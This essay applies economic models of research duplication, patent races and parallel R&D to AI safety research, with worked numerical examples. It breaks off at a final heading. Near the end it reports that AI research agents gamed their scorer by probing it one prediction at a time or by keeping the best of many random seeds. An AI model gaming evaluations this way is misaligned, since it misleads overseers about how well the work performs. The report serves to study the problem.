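# Economic models of duplicated research and what they imply for AI safety work

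## What duplication, capture and spillover mean in research

The economics of research is the study of how much money and talent a society puts into research, which problems they go to, and who gains from the results. Economists began to model research formally in the late 1950s, mostly with industrial invention in mind. They have repeatedly concluded that competing organisations tend to spend too little on results that mostly benefit others, and can spend too much on results that reward only the first finder. Both problems are relevant to AI safety research, the technical work of making AI systems behave as intended and limiting the harm they can do, because competing companies do much of it.

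### Why knowledge is unlike other goods

Economists call a good nonrival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A recipe is nonrival because two people who share it can both cook from it on the same night. A pair of shoes is not, since, as Pollock (2008) points out in *The Economics of Knowledge*, two people who share a pair each have shoes half the time. A good is excludable when its owner can keep other people from using it.

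*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) sorts goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. An oil reserve is both, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish are rival, but it is hard to keep people from catching them. A satellite network is nonrival, but its operator can exclude people, so economists call it a club good. A stable climate is a public good because it is nonrival and nobody can exclude others from it.

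A research result can be a club good or a public good, depending on whether its finder publishes it. A training method that a lab keeps secret is a club good, because the lab can exclude others from using it. Once the lab publishes the method, it becomes a public good. Rivals can then use it with little more effort than reading the paper, and the lab cannot take it back.

### The case that markets fund too little research

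In 1959 Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" that basic research is often useful in fields far from the one where it began. The firm that funds it can use only the findings that suit its own products, and the rest of the value goes to others.

Three years later, Kenneth Arrow generalized the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which gave three reasons why a competitive market will underfund research. The first is risk. Nobody can predict what research will produce from the money spent on it, and firms cannot insure themselves against failure, because a researcher with a guaranteed payout has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect fix.

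His second reason is that discoverers cannot keep control of what they find. Suppose elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that property is using the discovery and in principle owes something for it. An inventor who gets the idea of testing chemically related metals from the discovery also owes something, as does anyone who profits from that inventor's work. No patent law could cover all these debts. Selling the information directly is also hard, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. Information also leaks through use, and staff take it with them when they change employer.

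The third reason is that a discovery costs the same to make however many firms use it. Any price above the cost of passing it on excludes users who could have been served at no extra cost, but at a price of zero the discoverer earns nothing. A patent therefore funds research by restricting the use of its results, and Arrow saw no way for a private market to avoid this trade-off.

The *private value* of a result is what it is worth to whoever finds it, and its *social value* is what it is worth to everyone, including the finder. If a baker works out how to keep bread fresh for two more days, the private value is the baker's extra profit. The social value also includes the bread that customers no longer throw away and whatever other bakeries gain by copying the method.

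*Appropriability* is how much of the gains from a result the discoverer can keep. A baker's family may keep a change to the dough secret for years if nobody can taste it, but if the baker starts using paper bags with holes, every bakery on the street will copy them within days.

A *spillover* is an effect, good or bad, of one party's research on others who did not pay for it. When one bakery develops a better bag, a competing bakery gets a free idea if it can copy the bag and loses customers if it cannot.

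The *captured share*, *s*, measures appropriability as the fraction of a result's social value that goes to whoever finds it first. If a result has social value *V*, the finder receives *sV*. If the work costs *C* and is certain to succeed, a firm will pay for it when *sV* is greater than *C*, but the world as a whole gains whenever *V* is greater than *C*. A project that costs between *sV* and *V* is therefore worth doing but won't be done unless someone other than a profit-seeking firm pays for it. If a result is worth $100 million and *s* is 0.1, this applies to any project that costs between $10 million and $100 million.

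Estimates of *s* for ordinary inventions vary widely. A textbook chapter, *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation*, reports studies in which the original inventor receives between one-third and one-half of the total benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated about 2%, according to *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, and neither is about AI. Both imply that inventors capture only part of the benefit, as does the wider literature. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, cites evidence that research returns more to society than to the firms that pay for it. Gilbert adds that patents give little protection in many industries, where inventors depend on secrecy, a head start, or costly equipment that an imitator would also have to buy.

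Even a perfect patent would not bring *s* up to 1, and the shortfall is larger for bigger inventions. Arrow showed this with algebra. Suppose, for example, that competing firms make a product for $60 a unit, and that buyers take 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, so 40 units sell at $60. An inventor finds a way to make it for $50 and charges the firms a royalty. The royalty cannot exceed $10, because the firms can always go back to the old method. At a $10 royalty, the price stays at $60 and the inventor collects $400. With free use of the invention, the price would have dropped to $50, for a total gain of $450, so the inventor captures about 89% of what the invention could have been worth.

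If the invention instead cuts the cost to $10, the inventor earns the most by charging a royalty of $45 per unit, which lowers the price to $55 and brings in $2,025 on 45 units. Free use would have been worth $3,250, so the captured share falls to about 62%. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

Arrow expected the worst underfunding in basic research, whose output is mainly an input to other people's research. A firm can profit from such work only by keeping others from using it, which slows everyone's research, quite possibly including the firm's own. He proposed funding from governments or other bodies that do not need to make a profit. Nelson reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, preferring universities and public laboratories because they are more used to publishing.

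Almost fifty years later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of this but had two regrets. One was that both early papers explained universities as a fix for a market failure, which explains little about how science works. The other, which matters more for calculations, was that the papers treated the uncertainty of research as a matter of known odds, when researchers had often not even imagined the path their work would take. Using a formula that contains a lab's chance of success per year means assuming that such a number exists. It roughly does for a well-defined engineering problem, but for a new research field it may be little better than a guess.

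### The case that markets can also fund too much

Pollock credits Yoram Barzel with raising the opposite worry in 1968, that inventors competing to be first may introduce new technologies too early. From the late 1970s, economists built mathematical models of patent races, in which several firms pursue one discovery and the winner takes the whole reward. These models disagree about a great deal, but Pollock finds that they consistently show spending on research can be too high as well as too low. It can be too high because a firm that wins by a week collects the whole reward, even though the world got the invention only a week sooner.

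The extra spending in such a race goes largely to *duplication*, which means two or more teams working toward the same result when one success would serve all. Two flatmates who each buy milk on the way home have duplicated an errand. An industrial example is the steamboat, which Fulton, Stevens, Symington and several others all got working within a few years of one another (Nelson 1959, *The Economics of Invention*).

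Duplication in this sense is not always wasteful, since the second team may succeed where the first fails. Rerunning a published experiment to check whether its result was right does not count as duplication, because the second team is trying to find out something different from the first.

### Who does AI safety research, and for what reward

Four kinds of organisation do most AI safety work: frontier labs, universities, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The frontier labs are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable AI models, and they have their own safety teams.

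Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, consider three commercial incentives for labs to do safety work: a reputation for safety attracts staff and customers, some safety work is necessary to comply with the law, and some makes the product more useful, which brings in revenue directly. They leave out the values of staff and leadership, although the founders of all three companies gave reducing large-scale AI risks as a motive. They argue that nobody can say how such values translate into a choice between research topics, and that the companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes the point more bluntly, contrasting the labs' public mission statements with their incentive to beat competitors and gain market share.

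Academics work for scientific credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes first. Nonprofits work for a mission and have to keep their donors convinced that they are serving it. Government institutes have a public mandate and public money. None of these outsiders has a frontier model to sell, so they lose no customers when their results help every lab equally. That makes them natural candidates for the work that Arrow thought markets would neglect. They can still duplicate each other's work, because a race for credit can draw many researchers to the same problem, much as a race for a patent does.

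### Two kinds of safety research

*Product safety research* is safety work that also makes a lab's own product more useful, reputable or lawful, such as training a chatbot not to insult its users. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, and someone has to train the model not to do it again. The business that deploys the model bears much of the harm from such failures, so it has a reason to pay to fix them.

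Tsoy models one AI provider selling access to several competing firms, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, but the provider may invest too little because its negotiated access fees return only part of the value its safety work creates for everyone else.

*Shared-risk safety research* is safety work whose main benefit is lowering the risk of large-scale harm, a risk that everyone shares. One example is assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system, which has its own section in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Another is the study of "model organisms" of misalignment, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately build to deceive or otherwise misbehave, so that they can test whether safety techniques work on them. Only one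 of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from three leading labs was about model organisms.

When a lab makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, several billion people who are not its customers also benefit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Blomquist and colleagues add that companies are tempted to free-ride, since each can benefit from safety that others pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies fixed, upfront costs as a further obstacle to more exploratory research, and concludes that such research is probably undersupplied.

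Many projects are both kinds at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique. It also turned out to make chatbots more helpful, which is a large part of why companies use it. A shared test of AI systems is also mixed. Its maker may gain some standing, but regulators, corporate buyers and rival researchers all use the test without paying, so *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats such tests as a public good.

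The two kinds of project are the ends of a scale, and the captured share is high at the product end and low at the shared-risk end. Laws can move a project along this scale. For example, if a government requires companies to explain their models' decisions, research on how models reach decisions gains commercial value it didn't have before.

A safety problem has too many teams if the last one to join adds less expected social value than its people and money would have added elsewhere, and too few if one more team would add more than that. A low captured share keeps teams away and a prize for being first draws them in, and both can affect the same problem. There can therefore be a shortage of safety researchers overall while five teams pursue the same result. This matters to outside funders as much as to labs. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what the companies are likely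 to do anyway may waste their money on duplicating it.

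## Why a race for one result draws too much effort

When a lab joins a race, most of its expected gain comes from the chance of taking a prize that another lab would have won anyway. Patent-race models show how large that share is, and the simplest version takes a few lines of algebra.

### The basic model

Suppose *N* labs are trying to build a reliable test for whether an AI model is lying. Each lab has the same *arrival rate*, *h*, its chance per year of solving the problem. At *h* = 0.25, a lab working alone takes four years on average. This chance does not depend on how its rivals are doing or on how long it has been trying. The first lab to succeed takes a prize *V* and the others get nothing. To isolate the effect of racing, let *V* also be the full social value of the result, although a real lab would capture only part of that value.

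Until somebody finds the result, its value shrinks at the *loss rate*, *d*. If delay alone reduces the value, *d* works like an interest rate, and *d* = 0.05 means a year's delay removes about 5% of the value. A deadline can also cause the loss. If the test is useful only before a dangerous model is released, and the release could happen at any time, *d* = 0.5 means the release comes after two years on average.

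Think of the deadline as one more runner in the race. The labs finish at a combined rate of *Nh* and the deadline arrives at rate *d*, so the chance that a particular lab comes first is its own rate divided by the total. Its expected prize is therefore

*Vh* / (*Nh* + *d*).

Discounting leads to the same formula. The chance that nobody has finished by time *t* is e^(−*Nht*), and a prize won at time *t* is worth *V*e^(−*dt*) today. Multiplying these two terms together and by *h*, then integrating over all future dates, gives the formula.

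Society does not care which lab wins, so the race as a whole is worth *N* times as much, or *VNh* / (*Nh* + *d*). To find what the last lab adds, subtract the value of the same race with *N* − 1 labs. After some cancelling, this leaves

*Vhd* / ((*Nh* + *d*)((*N* − 1)*h* + *d*)).

The lab's expected prize is 1 + (*N* − 1)*h*/*d* times the value it adds. With no rivals, the two are equal, so the lab has the right incentive. Each rival raises the ratio by *h*/*d*.

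With four labs, *h* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.05, the fourth lab expects to win 0.238*V* but adds only 0.015*V* to the total expected winnings, so its incentive to join is 16 times too strong. The other 0.223*V* comes out of the first three labs' expected winnings. The fourth lab benefits society by cutting the average wait for a solution from 16 months to 12, and at a discount rate of 5% a year those four months are worth little.

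If *d* is 0.5 instead, the fourth lab expects 0.167*V* and adds 0.067*V*, a factor of 2.5. It still saves four months, but now there is a fair chance that time would have run out during them. Duplication is therefore less wasteful when the result is urgent, and this does not depend much on the deadline being unpredictable. If everyone knows that the result becomes useless in exactly two years, and nobody discounts, the factor for the fourth lab is still about 2.5.

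Difficulty has a similar effect. If each lab has only a 1% chance of success per year, the fourth lab's factor is 1.6 even at *d* = 0.05, because its rivals will probably not solve the problem soon. The worst duplication should therefore occur on problems that several labs could solve quickly and whose solutions nobody needs urgently.

The model also shows how many labs will join. Suppose the prize is $100 million and each lab pays $9 million at the start to join. At *d* = 0.05, ten labs join, since the tenth still expects to win $9.8 million. Society would do best with one, because even the second lab adds only $7.6 million in value, less than its $9 million cost. The ten labs together spend $90 million on a race worth $98 million, leaving a gain of only $8 million. At *d* = 0.5, nine labs join when three would be best, but the resulting loss is about $32 million, compared with $66 million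 at *d* = 0.05.

### How hard each lab works

In this version every lab works at a fixed pace. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) instead lets each firm choose how much to invest, all of it committed at the start, and firms that invest more tend to make the discovery sooner. Loury found that a firm invests less when it has more rivals, because its investment is less likely to pay off. Total effort still rises with the number of firms, so the discovery comes sooner.

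Loury found two kinds of waste, even when the prize equals the result's value to society. If the number of firms is fixed, each invests more than is best for society because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning. If any firm can enter, too many do. When every extra dollar buys less speed than the one before, the number of entrants has no limit. When a project needs a minimum of staff and equipment to start, firms enter until expected profits reach zero, and by then each firm is too small to work at the lowest cost.

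A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed Loury's model so that firms pay a fixed sum to enter and then a running cost that stops as soon as any firm wins. This reverses Loury's result about rivalry, and each firm now works faster when it has more rivals. More rivals reduce the value of still being in the race tomorrow, so a firm gains more by winning today. Working faster is also less of a commitment because the running cost will stop sooner. Loury's two welfare results still hold.

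Loury's result and Lee and Wilde's differ less than they seem to. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, put both models into one notation, so they can be compared using the same numbers. Suppose that an arrival rate of *h* costs *h*²/2, paid once in Loury's model and every year in Lee and Wilde's. Let the prize be 0.23 in the same units and the discount rate 5%. When the number of firms rises from two to four, each firm's arrival rate falls from 0.239 to 0.204 in Loury's model and rises from 0.166 to 0.199 in Lee and Wilde's. But each firm's expected total cost in Lee and Wilde's model falls by about a third, because the race is much shorter. Vickers considered it somewhat misleading to call the two findings opposites, since one concerns total spending and the other a rate of spending.

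Safety research probably fits Lee and Wilde's version better. Most of its cost is salaries and computing time, and a lab can move both to another problem once a rival publishes the answer. A project that depends on one very large training run is closer to Loury's.

Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz were less sure that too many firms would enter. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), they found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, while competition in selling existing products slows it compared with a monopoly. They assumed that each firm ignores its own effect on the pace of the race. Vickers notes that each firm then works at the most efficient scale, but there may be more or fewer firms than is best for society. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that firms may take too few risks in a market that moves too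 fast, which matters when nobody knows which approach will work.

### What happens when one lab pulls ahead

In all these models, the labs are level until one of them suddenly wins. A real project has intermediate steps, and a lab that learns its rival is two steps ahead may well give up. If it does, much of the duplicated spending never takes place.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players moving towards a finishing line, with no luck involved and each able to see the other's position. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it, if at all, only in the first stage. A player can deter its opponent by being closer to the line, valuing the prize more, being more patient or making progress at lower cost.

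Luck weakens this result but does not remove it. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) extends Lee and Wilde's model to a project with two equally difficult stages, which could represent research and development. Two firms compete, and each knows immediately when the other finishes the first stage. The leader always spends more than the follower. If the follower catches up, both firms speed up, because the former leader now has more to lose and the former follower has more to win.

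The follower spends less because its next success would only bring it level with the leader, and in a tied race it would expect to collect less than half the prize. If that amount is less than the lowest expected cost of finishing the stage, it quits. Before entering, the firm had some chance of leading, so it can be right to start a project and right to abandon it a year later, even if it has learned nothing new about how hard the problem is.

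Grossman and Shapiro also ran simulations over a wide range of prizes, costs and discount rates. Followers were most likely to quit when fixed running costs were high, the prize was small, firms discounted the future heavily or working faster was expensive. Followers that stayed in usually cut their spending. Falling behind never made a firm work harder in the simulations, although a simple example showed that it could. Harris and Vickers found a similar pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap closes.

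The size of the lead needed to end a race depends on whether the follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that a tiny lead can end competition if the leader can ensure it remains the favourite at every stage. If the follower can jump ahead with one good result, competition continues.

Laggards can give up in time only if they know they are behind. Grossman and Shapiro acknowledged that firms in practice learn of each other's progress late, but left that case to later work. AI labs usually learn late too, because their rivals do not announce half-finished work. A safety team may spend months on a problem that a rival has nearly solved, so the simple model, with no leaders or followers, may describe secretive labs better than labs that publish as they go.

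### Which assumptions matter most

The conclusion that labs do too much depends above all on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, varied only this assumption in a model of two identical firms racing for a prize of 0.23, with a discount rate of 5%. He compared each firm's effort with the effort that would maximise their joint gain, which he treated as the gain to society. Each firm worked at a rate of 0.167 when the loser got nothing, about twice the best rate of 0.085. When the loser could copy the result immediately and for free, so that both firms gained 0.23, each worked at 0.073, little more than half the best rate of 0.129.

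Doraszelski describes this as a change from a game of preemption to a waiting game. A firm hurries if a rival's success would deprive it of the prize, but would rather let the rival do the work if it could then copy the result for free. Firms put in too much effort exactly when losing is worth less to them than continuing the race, and too little when losing is worth more. With Doraszelski's numbers, the two effects cancel out when the loser gets about 52% of what the winner gets.

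If an AI lab publishes a better way to detect deception, each of its rivals may gain nearly as much from it as the lab that paid for the work, so the race to find it should attract too little effort. But if labs want credit for finding it first, second place is worth much less, and the same problem can attract too much effort. The size of the prize alone does not determine which will happen.

In other models too, more competitors do not always mean more research. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* describes a market in which the number of firms affects neither the number of projects nor the effort put into each, and in which total research is less than would be best for society. Gilbert's survey of such models found that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the inventor gets exclusive rights to the result, and generally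 weakens it when others are free to invent and use the same thing, with important exceptions to both.

A less realistic assumption is that past work does not affect a lab's chance of discovery. Under a constant arrival rate, a lab that has worked for five years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that started yesterday. Vickers remarked that such models are not properly about races, because past effort counts in a race.

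In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) models firms whose chance of success at any moment depends partly on their current effort and partly on the knowledge they have built up, which can fade as staff leave. The equations generally have no exact solution, so he solved them numerically for two firms. A firm tends to reduce its effort as its knowledge grows, because its past work already improves its chance of winning. The firm that is behind has less knowledge to rely on and eventually works harder than the leader, although it may work less in the early stages if knowledge brings increasing returns.

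This pattern is the opposite of what Grossman and Shapiro found, but Doraszelski thought it was closer to how firms behave, and gave the sequencing of the human genome as an example. Celera Genomics, a company, entered that race in 1998, well behind the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work. Celera finished a draft in 2000. If laggards fight back like this, duplication continues until the end of the race instead of fading after the opening stage.

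In Grossman and Shapiro's model, progress means passing a milestone that a firm must pass before it can begin the next stage. In Doraszelski's, progress means accumulating knowledge, which improves a firm's chance of success at any moment. Work on a test for lying could resemble either. If building the test first requires a good set of known lies, the lab that has the set is a stage ahead. If the work is mostly trying ideas and learning from failures, a lab that is behind can still win with its next idea.

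Free entry is the easiest assumption to check against the facts in a given field. Some safety experiments require access to the internals of a frontier model, or enough computing power to train one, so only a few companies can do them. Anyone with a modest budget can run experiments on a small model that is free to download. The economic model therefore predicts more crowding in small-model work, if the rewards are similar. Limiting entry does not fully solve the problem, because in Loury's model each firm spends too much even when the number of firms is fixed.

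### Evidence from disk drives and drugs

Economists have found it hard to test these models, partly because company accounts seldom show what a firm spent on a particular problem. Studying the disk drive industry gave them a way around this. *is ai like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that makers competed to store more data in the same space, and the one with the densest drive could take considerable market share from the others.

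In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, after accounting for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and which firms joined or left the industry. The pattern was weaker where there were many entrants and among firms that made disk drives for their own use. In both cases, a firm has less reason to watch a particular rival.

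Lerner's result counts against models in which laggards give up, at least for this industry, but it does not show that past knowledge explains the pattern. Lerner linked the pattern to a theory by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader has less to gain from a new product because it would replace the profits from its old one. Disk drives are also an imperfect test of a race for a single result, because they went through many rounds of improvement and a firm that lost one round could use what it had learned in the next.

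Drug discovery looks like a better place to find wasteful racing, since the first firm to patent a drug can earn a great deal from it. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) uses more than 17 years of internal records from ten large drug companies. The records show spending and results for each research programme, so the paper can compare what different companies did about the same opportunity. It covers only the search for promising compounds, not clinical trials, where competition may work differently.

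If companies were matching each other's moves, one company's spending on a programme should have risen and fallen with its rivals' spending. The correlation was very weak, and it did not persist once the authors allowed for technological opportunity, which would lead every company to invest at the same time even if none watched the others. Changes in spending showed no correlation. A company's own past spending on a programme was the best predictor of its current spending, which the authors attributed to the cost of changing course and to lasting differences between companies.

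Cockburn and Henderson also tested whether a rival's success left less for other companies to find, as it should in a winner-take-all race. They found that companies were more productive when their rivals were getting results. They took this as evidence of large spillovers, and concluded that the more extreme models of wasteful racing probably describe the industry badly. They did not claim that the industry spent the right amount, because they had no measure of what the drugs were worth to society. They also could not rule out strategic behaviour, because theorists have built models of rivalry that fit almost any pattern of spending.

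Spillovers during a race would make an extra lab more useful than the basic formula implies. If the fourth lab's arrival in the earlier example (*h* = 0.25, *d* = 0.05) raised every lab's rate to 0.30 because the teams learned from one another's papers, that lab would add 0.0225*V* instead of 0.015*V*. Its incentive to join would still be about 11 times too strong, compared with 16 times without spillovers. A fourth team would be worth its cost in such a race only if most of what it learned were useful for other problems.

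## When several attempts at the same problem are worth paying for

In the basic race model, every lab would solve the problem if it kept going long enough, so an extra lab only makes the solution arrive sooner. But real approaches can fail outright. If nobody can tell beforehand which one will work, a second team may determine whether the problem gets solved at all.

### Nelson's fighter planes

At RAND, Richard Nelson studied how many competing aircraft designs the US Air Force should pay for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

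He published a fuller version in 1961 with a made-up example, which Scherer (2011) works through in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing it shows whether the design is good (a 40% chance) or poor (60%). A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one otherwise.

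With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months, so the duplicate prototype saves both money and time. A third adds $2.8 million to the expected cost but saves about four more months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are the best choice.

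Scherer objects that Nelson considered only plans that test designs at the same time. The Air Force could instead build one prototype and start another only if the first turned out poor. Trying up to three designs this way costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. This is better than testing three at once if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000. The case for parallel work therefore depends largely on urgency, as it did in the race model, where a high loss rate made extra labs less wasteful.

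In Scherer's own models, a funder should also back more approaches when each is less likely to work and when success would bring larger benefits. Choosing the right number of attempts matters much more than how the funder spreads them over time. Delaying some projects becomes more attractive if earlier ones produce information that helps them, while parallel work becomes more attractive if teams working at the same time help one another or if a second success is valuable in itself.

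The atomic bomb project was both urgent and uncertain. American officials initially backed five ways of making fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so if officials had funded only the favourite, their choice would have depended heavily on when they made it.

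### What happens when the teams think alike

Nelson multiplies 0.6 by itself, which is right only if one design's failure doesn't make the next more likely to fail. But research teams read the same papers and often share beliefs about what will work.

Suppose three teams each have a 0.3 chance of building a reliable test for lying. If their outcomes are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66. If their outcomes are fully correlated, all three succeed or fail together, and the probability that at least one succeeds is still 0.3.

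A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose all three methods assume that a model represents its own lies internally in a consistent way. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is, each team has a 60% chance of success. Each team's overall chance is still 0.3, but the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.47.

| How the teams' chances are related | At least one succeeds | Added by the third team | Each team's expected share of the prize |
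|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| One shared assumption | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Fully correlated | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

With the shared assumption, no number of teams can raise the probability of success above 0.5. The third team adds only 0.048, although its own chance of success is the same as that of each of the other two. A project that does not need the assumption would add 0.058, even with only a 10% chance of working. A funder who ranks proposals one at a time by their chance of success would choose the third team over this project, even though the project would add more.

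The last column of the table assumes that each team is equally likely to collect the prize. Its figures are always higher than what the third team adds, and the gap matters most when the teams think alike. If the prize is $100 million and entering costs $12 million, a third team enters whether the teams are independent or share assumptions, but it is worth its cost only if they are independent. Pankaj Tandon's 1983 paper "Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research" examines this problem of excessive entry, which correlation makes worse.

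Teams can choose different approaches to the same problem. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) studied how two rivals make that choice. To isolate it, they fixed the number of teams and, in their main model, gave the winner the full social value of the result. The teams still chose approaches that were more similar than would be best for society.

When a team moves to a less obvious approach, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where the team fails. Society benefits because it needs only one success, but the team isn't rewarded for this benefit.

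Dasgupta and Maskin also have a version in which each team either succeeds or fails. Each team picks a point on a line from 0 to 1, with the obvious approaches, which are the most likely to work, in the middle. The correlation between the teams' outcomes is 1 minus the distance between their points. For example, suppose the chance of success is 30% in the middle and falls along a parabola to 20% at each end, and two successful teams split the prize.

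Each team then settles about 0.16 from the middle, on opposite sides. Each has a 29% chance of success, the correlation between their successes is 0.67, and at least one succeeds 36% of the time. The best distance for society would be 0.35 from the middle. Each team's chance would then drop to 25%, but because the correlation would fall to 0.30, at least one would succeed 38% of the time.

This depends on unusual approaches being more expensive or less likely to work. If they were just as good, the rivals would spread out as far as possible without encouragement, because each also prefers to win alone. Dasgupta and Maskin called their conclusion tentative, though they ended by complaining that academics work on projects that are "far too similar". A funder who pays extra for an unusual approach is supporting work that competition undersupplies, provided the approach has some real chance of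 working.

### Three jobs for a second team

In all these economic models, a second team tries a different approach to an unsolved problem. A second team can also make an independent check, asking the original question again to find out whether the first team made a mistake. Or it can make a transfer check, applying the first team's method to a different AI model or dataset to see whether it still works. In a footnote, Dasgupta and Maskin call independent confirmation "a different matter altogether".

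Checks also lose their value when they are too similar to the original work. Suppose 70% of results in a field are right, and a careful check confirms 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A confirmed result is then right with probability 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06) = 0.91. But if the checkers reuse the first team's flawed data, they may confirm 90% of the wrong results too. The probability then stays at 0.70, so the money spent on the check is wasted.

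Safety research needs different approaches wherever no existing method works well. It also needs checks more than most engineering does, because its failures can stay hidden. For example, a test for whether a model is lying may miss the most skilful lies and still look good until a lab has relied on it to release a dangerous model.

Transfer checks are probably the more valuable of the two kinds. Researchers often develop methods on small models because experiments on them are quick and cheap, but the largest risks come from the most capable models. Rerunning the original experiment can show that a method worked on a small model and still leave a lab with little idea whether the method will work on the lab's own models.

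### Nine agents with the same ideas

AI agents can now do some of this research, which makes extra attempts much cheaper. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes teams of nine agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

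The agents worked mainly on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

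The nine agents that did this each began with a different, deliberately vague direction. One direction was to try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to reweight the training data. Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents without separate directions. In both teams, the agents ran their own experiments but shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code.

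The undirected agents improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that score as almost triple the human result, which means a little under 0.69. Nine similar attempts therefore still had some value.

To measure diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the mix at each step. Entropy is 0 bits if all the agents are working in one family, and about 3.2 bits if nine agents are each working in a different one. Without separate directions, entropy fell quickly as the agents gathered around a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Separate directions largely prevented this drop.

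More detailed instructions did not help. In earlier trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas were again heavily concentrated on self-training, many of them failed in practice, and the agents did much worse.

The main comparison used only one team of nine agents per condition, so luck could explain part of the difference in scores. The cause of the crowding is also uncertain. The agents were copies of one model, so they might have had the same ideas even in isolation, but they also read one another's results on the forum and could have copied whatever was working. Running the same agents without the forum would separate the two explanations.

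The winning methods then had to pass transfer checks. Anthropic reports that the best one, with no changes beyond its settings, scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

A harder check applied one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the original setting, but here it brought an improvement of only 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup was poor, not that the approach cannot work. They tried only one method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences. Still, a second team that only repeated the original experiment would not have discovered the problem.

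The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the authors had predicted. Some worked out correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very tight, so the authors recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets. When attempts are cheap and numerous, some will score well by luck or by cheating, so more of the budget should go to checks.

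### Two proofs on the same day

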